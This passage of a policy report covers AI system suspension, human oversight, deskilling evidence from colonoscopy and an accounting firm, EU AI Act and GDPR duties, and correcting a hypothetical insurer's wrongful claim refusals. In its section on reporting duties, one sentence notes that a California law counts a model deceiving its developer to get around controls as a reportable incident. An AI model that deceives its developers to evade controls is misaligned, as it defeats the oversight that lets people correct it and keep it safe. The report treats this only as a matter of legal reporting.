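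This objection applies to any operator that chooses human approval over suspension. The operator can tell customers that a person checks every decision, which sounds reassuring even if that person has only 72 seconds for each decision.

Green himself mentions Allegheny County as an exception. One county cannot outweigh the rest of his evidence, but it suggests that oversight can work in the right circumstances. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as effective only if it makes harm rarer or less severe, counting any harm the human intervention causes.

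Green would let an agency combine an algorithm with human oversight if it first published evidence that the combination works and the public could review and approve it. These positions differ mainly on what to do when that evidence is missing, as it usually will be during an emergency. An insurer with a fault to contain cannot wait for a public review. It could reasonably use human approval for a few days on decisions that it can correct later, provided that it measures from the start how many errors the reviewers catch. Green's objection becomes much stronger if the stopgap is still in place six months later.

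### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

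Four Polish centres introduced an AI detection tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

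*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
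| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study counted growths of at least five millimetres, not adenomas, so the percentages are comparable only within each row.

Deskilling may not explain the whole fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate. Even with AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance. But if something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find that winter, it would have lowered the later rates both with and without AI.

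A change in workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report the time doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could greatly affect how much they found.

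Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the change in workload as a possible source of error. They also note that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the study gives no sign that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths.

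The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. These doctors had gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors improved while the tool was on, and afterwards their adjusted rate was about the same as at the start. But three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the practice they got during the study could have hidden some loss of skill.

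The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after the tool is removed. If so, people would perform worst in the first days of a suspension, and a second person should check a larger sample of their decisions during that time.

There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline, though growing experience could have masked a loss there too. The Polish result is a reason for operators to test their own staff, but not an estimate of how much skill those staff have lost.

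### An accounting firm that forgot part of the job

The doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves, even with AI. But the insurer's reviewers do not see most of the claims that the system decides, so their situation is closer to that of the northern European accounting firm in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines automation to include ordinary rule-based software as well as AI.

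In 2008 the firm began using a program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The program calculated how much value each asset lost every year, which can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and produced a finished tax report. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. They rarely used the program's feature for explaining its calculations. One employee had the job of keeping up with the rules and teaching the others.

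In 2015 managers dropped the program to simplify the firm's computer systems. The replacement could not do this work, and the employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the accountants had not known the program had been recording them. The firm had to hire consultants from the program's maker to trace and correct the errors.

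The accountants then relearned the work from old records, the program's manual and tax law. Managers made training compulsory, and staff solved example cases together and wrote down what they learned. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after they lost the program. Few operators could keep a feature off for that long while their staff learned to do its work.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based their case study of one firm on interviews and did not test anyone's skill before or after. Only four employees described losing the skill themselves. Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the work. An organisation can therefore lose a skill without any individual forgetting it, as experienced people leave and new ones have no reason to learn it.

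The firm's most costly mistake was leaving out a step that nobody knew existed. A drill that only times reviewers' decisions on claims would not reveal such an omission. The insurer should list everything its system does with a claim, including routine steps such as checking whether another policy already covers the loss. It can then have a reviewer process a few old claims without the system and compare the complete records, not just the decisions.

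Frimpong (*AI Debris*, 2026) argues more generally that withdrawing an AI system does not restore the human ability it displaced. The paper has no new data, and people rarely collect data on this question. For example, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down applications from women, but Frimpong found no independently verified account of how the tool affected recruiters' later judgement.

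### Bringing people back

Ford kept its AI inspection system, which uses cameras to check parts in 33 plants, while hiring veteran engineers for other work. It hired 350 of them over three years, including some former employees, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). A company statement in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) says that some of the 350 were internal promotions. The engineers train younger staff, review designs for possible failures and reprogram AI tools that work badly, but they did not take over inspection from the cameras.

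The Ford case is therefore better seen as evidence that a company needs experienced people to correct its AI, not as an example of a human fallback. A Ford vice president admitted that the company had wrongly expected AI and its own design requirements to be enough. Ford later rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, but it had made too many other changes for the rise to be attributed to the engineers alone.

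In March 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's moderators out of the office, so the company let its software remove more videos without a person checking them first. It later handed those decisions back to people.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |

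YouTube reinstated about a quarter of the appealed videos in the earlier period and half in the later one. Reinstatements doubled from about seven to 14 per 1,000 removals. That September the company said it was bringing more human moderators back. These figures do not show how accurate the software could have been, because YouTube had chosen to remove too much rather than leave harmful videos up. They also exclude wrongly removed videos whose owners did not appeal. YouTube could reverse the change within months partly because it still had moderators who knew its rules.

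Meta may find this harder. The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* reports that by June 2026 the company had replaced about half of the human moderation on Facebook and Instagram with AI, and that it aimed to exceed 90 percent by the end of the year. According to the same entry, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, was concerned that systematic errors could affect millions of posts. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news stories, so it is a weak source for the Board's exact position.

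Different human moderators tend to make different mistakes, while a single AI model can repeat the same mistake on every similar post. Finding such a mistake takes people who know how the rules should apply. If the remaining moderators see only the posts that the AI finds difficult, they will get little practice with ordinary ones. Former moderators could return, but they would not know the rules Meta had changed since they left. If Meta reaches its target, it should keep some moderators deciding a random sample of all posts without seeing the AI's answers. This would maintain their skill and let Meta measure the AI's errors.

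### Conditions for useful review

Giving people enough time for each case is the measure with the best experimental support, since studies have linked time pressure to overreliance on AI. None of those studies tested a team that had just taken over from a suspended system. Even so, the insurer's reviewers will probably do more good by deciding 1,000 claims properly than by glancing at all 10,000.

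Reviewers also need information that does not come from the faulty system. Access to such information is a likely reason for the screeners' success in Allegheny County, but no one has tested its effect separately there. The insurer can have its reviewers record a decision from the original documents before they see the system's decision. Budzyń and colleagues propose studying whether "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think a case through for themselves, could protect against deskilling.

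Reviewers need the authority to overrule a system, but the American judges show that this authority is not enough. Reviewers must also be able to use it in practice. Allegheny's screeners dismissed a third of the reports with mandatory flags, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overruling should not harm a reviewer's career, as it could if managers reward speed. The insurer should therefore drop its daily targets for reviewers who are checking a suspect system.

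Regular practice without the system is a sensible precaution, but none of these studies tested whether it prevents deskilling or how much practice people need. The insurer could find out by having half of its reviewers work without the system's outputs one day a month. After a year, both halves would decide the same kind of settled claims unaided. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3 and 6 percent, the insurer would need about 750 claims from each half, which would take each reviewer about a day and a half.

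Seeded test cases are claims with known answers that the insurer slips into the reviewers' queue, some with a deliberately wrong decision from the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training, though this is advice rather than an experimental result. Other kinds of training have not eliminated automation bias, so the insurer should expect seeded cases to be more reliable for measuring it than for curing it. The insurer also needs to include correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The software must keep the deliberately wrong decisions from reaching customers.

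If the reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, their true catch rate is probably between 64 and 86 percent. That estimate is a better basis for planning than a figure from a child welfare hotline. With a catch rate of 75 percent and the same 3 percent rate of wrongful reversals, approval would leave about 29 wrong decisions among the 300 storm claims. Deciding those claims without the system would still be better, unless the reviewers had lost so much skill that they got more than about 10 percent wrong on their own.

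## Legal duties and powers to suspend AI systems

The law can limit the insurer's freedom to decide whether to stop its claims system and how much of the work to give to people. An operator may have to suspend a dangerous system, either on its own initiative or because an authority orders it to, and may have to involve a person in decisions it would rather automate. The European Union has the most detailed rules on suspension, but as of December 2026 most of them do not apply yet.

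### When an operator must stop

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and AI that serves as a safety part in products such as lifts. The list includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling claims, so the insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk. A bank that found a similar fault in its loan system would be subject to the high-risk duties.

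The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer of a high-risk system to build in a way to stop it. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not define a safe state. A program that ranks job applicants can probably just stop ranking them and keep their applications, but a machine that stops in front of a fire engine is not in a safe state. The article also does not require anyone to be ready to take over the system's work.

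The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately if it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer does not have to know the cause or get the developer's agreement first.

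Article 26 does not mention the cost of an interruption, which is half of the insurer's stopping rule. But the Act's definition of risk comes from a product safety law, which counts only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A bank could argue that an occasional, easily corrected mistake stays within that limit, but it would struggle to argue this about a fault that wrongly refused nearly a third of applicants from one region.

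EU legislators reached a provisional deal in May 2026 to delay these duties, and adopted it on 8 July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

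| Article of the AI Act | Who has the duty or power | What it covers | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Developers and deployers | Banned systems and uses | Yes |
| 14 | Developers | A way to stop a high-risk system | No |
| 20 | Developers | Correcting or withdrawing a high-risk system | No |
| 26 | Deployers | Suspending a high-risk system | No |
| 55 | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models | Reporting serious incidents | Yes |
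| 73 | Developers | Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems | Formally, but probably without effect |
| 79 | National authorities | Ordering correction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, but not yet for high-risk duties |
| 93 | The European Commission | Restricting or recalling a general-purpose model | Yes |

The newest of the bans took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer that did not intend its system for this breaks the ban only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The developer must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

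This standard is more lenient than the one the Dutch court applied to Grok in March, when it asked whether xAI had made such images impossible. A single test that produced such an image would not necessarily prove a breach of the ban. The ban on images of adults is also narrower than the public complaints about Grok, because it covers only images that show intimate parts or sexual activity. It would cover some of the January 2026 pictures with transparent clothing, but not many of the bikini pictures from that month.

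Britain has no equivalent of Article 26. As Shelby explains, its Financial Conduct Authority has repeatedly declined to write rules specifically for AI and relies on general ones, such as firms' duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers. A British insurer would have to work out for itself whether those rules require it to suspend an AI system.

The US government has clearer instructions for its own agencies than for private companies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, and must stop using systems that fall short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice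 if following it would increase the overall risk or badly impede critical work. Waivers let agencies consider the harm that suspending a system would do, but they also let an official who wants to keep a system running argue that suspension would be too harmful.

### Whom the operator must tell

Under Article 20, a developer that corrects or withdraws a high-risk system must inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk, the developer must also inform the authorities. A deployer that suspends a system under Article 26 must notify the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Neither article requires anyone to tell the people the system has already harmed.

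The Act has separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the AI system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. If the investigation is unfinished, the developer can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and fill in the rest later.

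Sources give different start dates for this duty. *Article 73*, on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026, the general start date for the Act. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. Both answers have a basis in the text, because lawmakers delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but did not delay Article 73 itself. The later dates make more sense in practice, since an operator cannot report an incident with a high-risk system until the Act classifies some systems as high-risk.

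Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) does not cover this duty. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model may eventually have to report the same failure under both articles.

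Companies in some industries will also have to report to their usual regulators. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that where an industry already has equivalent reporting rules, Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. A company in such an industry would have to decide within days whether a fault was discriminatory or just inaccurate, because that determines who receives the report.

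The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a shorter deadline. An organisation has 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A leak like the one from GLM-5.3 could trigger this duty for the companies responsible for the exposed data. The insurer's storm fault would not, because wrongly refusing a claim is not a breach of data security.

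A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Some incidents count even if no one has been hurt, for example when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law does not require the developer to suspend the model.

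### Who can order a stop

National authorities in the EU can evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. If the system also breaks the AI Act, they must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the operator at most 15 working days to comply. If the operator doesn't comply, the authority can itself restrict or ban the system.

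According to the Act's preamble, which Springlex reproduces, the power covers only high-risk systems, banned systems and those that break the transparency rules, such as the duty to label some AI-generated content. Until the high-risk rules begin, national authorities can use it only against the other two groups.

The procedure is also a slow way to contain a fault. If an authority gave the insurer 15 working days and the insurer used all of them, its faulty claims system would make about 1,900 extra wrong decisions in that time. It would make more during the evaluation beforehand. Such an order is most useful against an operator that refuses to stop, and it cannot replace the operator's own switch.

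Since August 2026, the AI Office has had sole responsibility for enforcing the Act against most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and against AI built into very large online platforms. These include many of the best-known AI products, and Grok on X appears to qualify on both grounds. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and demand corrections. A company that disobeys faces a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office must share its preliminary findings before it decides that a company has broken the Act, which protects the company from a hasty mistake but takes time.

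The Commission can also act against a model rather than a product. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is necessary and appropriate. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with these requests.

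Other authorities can stop an AI system without using the AI Act. Data protection authorities can ban the processing of personal data, and Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, before the Act existed. The Dutch court issued its order against xAI and X five weeks after Offlimits applied for it, while the Commission's investigation of Grok had lasted more than ten months by December. Victims who need a quick result may therefore do better with an urgent court case, if somebody can afford to bring one.

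Since April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has had the power to restrict part of a driverless service, so it does not have to choose between closing a useful service and leaving a known danger in place. It used this power in November to restrict Waymo on freeways. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives the federal government no comparable power.

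### When a person must decide

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the insurer if it has customers in the EU. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

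The July regulation did not change Article 22. The Commission had proposed in a separate package to weaken it, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, noted that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and that the existing rules remain in force until the negotiators agree.

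In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking these rules. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It also deactivated the accounts of drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

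The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions, so it did not have to judge whether a reviewer had been too hurried or too deferential. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that the authority also found Uber had not properly informed the drivers. The fine was the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

Uber disputes the finding. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a question of fact. Its argument that suspensions were usually brief is weaker, because a driver who loses a week's income may be unable to pay the rent even if the account is later restored.

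The case therefore sets no minimum for human review. If the insurer's reviewers approved every decision, they would have 72 seconds per claim. This is more than Uber's drivers got, but it may still not be enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, reviewers who nearly always approve the AI system's answer may not count as having made the decision.

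Neither rolling back the AI nor replacing it with simple rules helps the insurer comply with Article 22, because the article covers all automated processing. Automatically paying small claims is unlikely to cause trouble, because few customers will contest a payment, but automatically refusing them might well break the law. After the Uber decision, automatically holding an urgent payment is risky too.

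Requests for human review could also take up much of the fallback staff's time. Suppose the AI system refuses one claim in ten, or 900 a day. If 5 percent of the refused customers normally ask for human review, the reviewers get 45 extra cases a day, about one person's work. If news of the storm fault raises the share to half, they get 450, which would occupy 11 of the 25 reviewers. The insurer should include these requests in its staffing plan, because they will arrive when it needs its reviewers for other work.

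Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules let companies automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, but companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a person's token approval should not exempt it from these rules. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, so a British insurer could automate refusals of car claims more freely than refusals of medical ones.

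### Incidents compared with the rules

Nobody can measure how well operators follow duties that have not taken effect. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, instead examined whether public reports of past incidents mention the steps that such rules require. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases with little relevance, which left 480.

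They then automatically searched the reports and database entries for signs of compliance with nine provisions. Two came from the AI Act, two from the GDPR and five from a voluntary framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown" counted as evidence that an operator had withdrawn a system.

By this measure, operators suspended, recalled or removed the system in 57.5 percent of the incidents, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Only 9.4 percent showed evidence of continuous monitoring. Among the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73, 82.9 percent showed no evidence of a formal report.

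Mumtaz and colleagues class many of these gaps as non-compliance, which is too strong. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not apply to any of the incidents, and a journalist would rarely know whether a company had monitored its system or filed a confidential report. They were more careful with the GDPR, which they considered relevant to 219 incidents, and found too little evidence to judge 92.2 percent of them. The figure for suspensions may be too high, because an article can contain the word "shutdown" without describing one.

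In the study, operators detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Operators at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5 percent of these incidents, compared with 5.3 percent of those that outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that faults which companies find and fix quietly may never reach the database. A more basic problem is that the researchers' test for monitoring partly depended on how an incident came to light. An operator that found its own fault was therefore very likely to pass, so the gap is little evidence of whether monitoring leads companies to comply with other requirements.

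### When duties conflict

A developer may have to repair a system at once and also preserve evidence of what went wrong. Article 20 requires immediate correction. Article 73 forbids the developer, when investigating a serious incident, from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. This limit is useful because changes can destroy evidence, as when Knight Capital's partial rollback erased the difference between the working servers and the faulty one.

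A developer can meet both duties, because Article 73 does not forbid suspension and requires the developer to notify the authorities, not to wait for their permission. The developer can switch the system off, save a copy of the faulty version, send an incomplete first report and then begin the repair. If people are in danger and the only quick remedy is to change the live system, the developer can send the notice within minutes and then make the change. This is harder for a deployer that rents its model, because only the developer can save a copy. The deployer's contract should require the developer to do so.

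Under the exemption for older systems, a developer could save money by patching a bad design instead of replacing it. After December 2027, a bank's old loan system could stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design did not change significantly. If the developer redesigned it to remove a serious fault, the new design would have to meet all the rules, including an assessment before release. Lawmakers could have avoided this incentive by letting developers make urgent safety repairs first and complete the assessment within a fixed time.

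Financial firms also have duties to keep their services running. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and British firms must already stay within the limits they set for disruption to important services. Shelby points out that these duties took effect well before the AI Act's high-risk rules. A firm usually defines its limit as a length of time without service, so suspending a system can breach the limit, while letting it keep giving wrong answers does not. A manager who looks only at the resilience rules therefore has a reason to leave a faulty system on.

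Neither set of laws requires the AI system to provide the service, so an insurer with a good fallback can obey both. An insurer without one would exceed its own limit on waiting claims within hours of a full suspension. In that case, it should hand the northern home claims back to people first and tell its regulator about the conflict, rather than quietly choose which rule to break.

Shelby notes that different departments usually handle the two sets of rules and rarely keep a shared list of systems. One department could therefore tell the claims manager on duty to stop while another says to continue. The insurer should decide in advance which instruction takes priority and include both departments in its rehearsals.

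Rules on deleting data can also hinder an investigation. Suppose the insurer suspects that its system refuses more valid claims from one ethnic group. The July regulation lets the insurer use sensitive data to check, if no other data would do, but requires it to delete that data once it has corrected the bias. Article 26, by contrast, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Before deleting the ethnic data, the insurer should list the claims it needs to reopen, so that it can still find the customers it wrongly refused. The list doesn't need to include anyone's ethnicity.

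## Correcting decisions the system already made

Listing the customers who were wrongly refused does not help them until somebody reopens their claims. Suppose the storm fault ran for ten days before the insurer noticed it, and the system made 90,000 decisions in that time and got about 1,800 wrong, 900 of them because of the fault. Even a perfect rollback on day eleven does not help a customer whose roof claim the system refused on day three.

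The refusal of her claim can also cause harm later. It stays in her claims history, where other staff and insurers may read it as a warning. If the insurer trains its next model on past decisions, the refusal will count as a correct answer. The fault turned about 90 payments a day into refusals, so the insurer's records show a refusal rate of 40 percent for northern storm claims instead of the usual 10. A new model could learn the fault from those records even after engineers removed it from the old one. Frimpong recounts that Amazon's recruiting tool picked up its bias against women in this way, from ten years of the company's own hiring decisions.

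### Finding the cases to reopen

The review should cover the period from the faulty version's first decision, even if complaints began later, until the last wrong letter or cached answer has gone out. If the insurer released the version gradually, the dates differ between customers, so the version number on each decision identifies the affected ones more reliably than the date. Staff should make corrections only in the live system and leave the records they saved before the rollback unchanged.

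Reviewers can then check a random sample to estimate how many decisions are wrong and where the errors lie. A sample of 400 takes ten reviewer-days and would contain about eight errors, so the total number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 800 to 3,500. About four of the eight errors would be in northern storm claims, even though only about 13 of the 400 claims would be of that kind. A second sample of 200 northern storm claims would contain about 62 errors and put the error rate for those claims between 25 and 38 percent. Even an insurer that already suspects the storm claims should draw the first sample, because the fault may have affected other customers who haven't complained.

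Reviewing the samples takes 15 reviewer-days and can save far more. The table is based on the assumptions that the system normally refuses one claim in ten and that 60 of the refused storm claims are for uninhabitable homes.

| What the insurer reopens | Decisions | Reviewer-days | Working days for five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from the ten days | 90,000 | 2,250 | 450 |
| All refusals | 9,900 | 248 | 50 |
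| All northern storm claims | 3,000 | 75 | 15 |
| Refused northern storm claims | 1,200 | 30 | 6 |
| Refused storm claims for uninhabitable homes | 60 | 1.5 | Less than half a day |

Reopening only the refused northern storm claims would catch all 900 decisions that the fault changed, and reviewers would reverse about three in four of the reopened claims. The 60 households without a usable home should come first, and five reviewers can decide their claims in under two and a half hours. If the reviewers worked through all 90,000 decisions in random order, those households would wait 225 working days on average.

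Reopening every claim could leave more customers with wrong decisions, because the reviewers get 3 percent of claims wrong. They would cut the errors among the 3,000 northern storm claims from 930 to about 90. But the system got only 1 percent of the other 87,000 claims wrong, so replacing all those decisions with the reviewers' would raise the errors from about 870 to about 2,600. If the insurer rechecks a group with few errors, a second reviewer should confirm each reversal.

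A list of refusals will leave out customers the system underpaid and those who gave up when it kept asking for more proof, so the insurer should also sample paid and abandoned storm claims.

### Telling customers, correcting copies and paying

The insurer should not wait for customers to appeal. If 5 percent of refused customers ask for a human review, as in a normal week, appeals would correct about 45 of the 900 wrongful refusals. The other 855 would stand unless those customers guessed that the insurer had made a mistake.

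Writing to all 1,200 refused customers at once would raise false hopes for the roughly 300 whom the insurer was right to refuse. Since the review takes only six working days, most letters can wait for the result. Staff should telephone the 60 most urgent households immediately, before they borrow money or sign a contract for repairs they cannot afford. The insurer should also extend any appeal deadline that falls during the review and not ask anyone to send the same photographs twice.

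After staff correct a decision, copies of the original may remain elsewhere. The broker has one, and the insurer may have passed a fraud warning to a register it shares with competitors. The insurer's own pricing software may use the refusal when the policy comes up for renewal. Staff need a list of these recipients and confirmation that each has made the correction. They should mark the original record as wrong and link it to the new decision, since deleting it would destroy evidence the customer may need. Anyone who trains a later model should use the corrected decisions.

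Compensation starts with the money the insurer originally owed, plus interest. Some customers will have lost more than that, for example because rain came through the roof while they waited. If working out each customer's exact loss takes a day, doing it for all 900 would take 900 reviewer-days, 30 times as many as reopening the claims. It would be quicker to pay a standard amount for the delay and offer an individual calculation to anyone who can show a larger loss. If 45 customers chose the calculation, it would take 45 reviewer-days.

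### What stays behind after a withdrawal

Frimpong calls the lasting effects of a withdrawn system "AI debris" and sorts them into six kinds. The insurer could find all six.

| Kind | What remains | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Distrust, even among people the system never harmed | Brokers send customers in stormy areas elsewhere |
| Accountability | Repairs for which nobody is responsible | No manager is in charge of the 1,200 refusals |
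| Capability | Staff who can no longer do the work unaided | Reviewers struggle to price roof damage |
| Data | Records that still contain the system's labels | A customer keeps a false fraud warning |
| Procedure | Working steps that assume the system still exists | Staff still send every northern storm claim for a second inspection |
| Equity | Particular people who still bear the harm | A family is still paying for a rented flat |

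The categories are useful mainly as a checklist. An insurer that corrected every decision could easily overlook the pointless second inspection, because no customer would report it as an error.

Frimpong also proposes a 13-step protocol. An organisation records why it is withdrawing the system, preserves the system's outputs and the decisions that followed, and documents what the system was for and how staff used it. It reviews incidents, checks its data for contamination, and looks for leftover procedures, lost skills, distrust and unfair effects. It then sets up appeals and redress, names someone responsible for the remaining risk, makes repairs, informs the public and records the lessons. Each step lists evidence an auditor could ask to see.

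Frimpong's proposal is conceptual, and he has not tried it on an organisation. Only one of his two examples, the Dutch case below, supports his claim that harm persists, because the aftermath of the other, Amazon's tool, is undocumented. The steps also need reordering for urgent cases, such as a household without shelter, because redress comes only after eight others, including an assessment of staff skills.

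Frimpong also acknowledges that following the protocol could help people sue an organisation, because the organisation must write down its own failures and name the person responsible. He expects few organisations to do this voluntarily, so he proposes that large customers require it in contracts or regulators require it by law, with some legal protection for those who report honestly.

### England's 2020 school grades

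England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had to correct A-level results for a whole year group in August 2020. The pandemic had stopped students from sitting these exams, which decide most university places, so teachers submitted a grade for each student. A statistical model then adjusted the grades to keep national results close to earlier years'. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2 percent. Students received the results on 13 August and protested. On 17 August the authorities announced that each student would get the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher.

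| Share of A-level entries graded A or above | 2019 | Model, 2020 | Final, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of England | 25.2% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Independent schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

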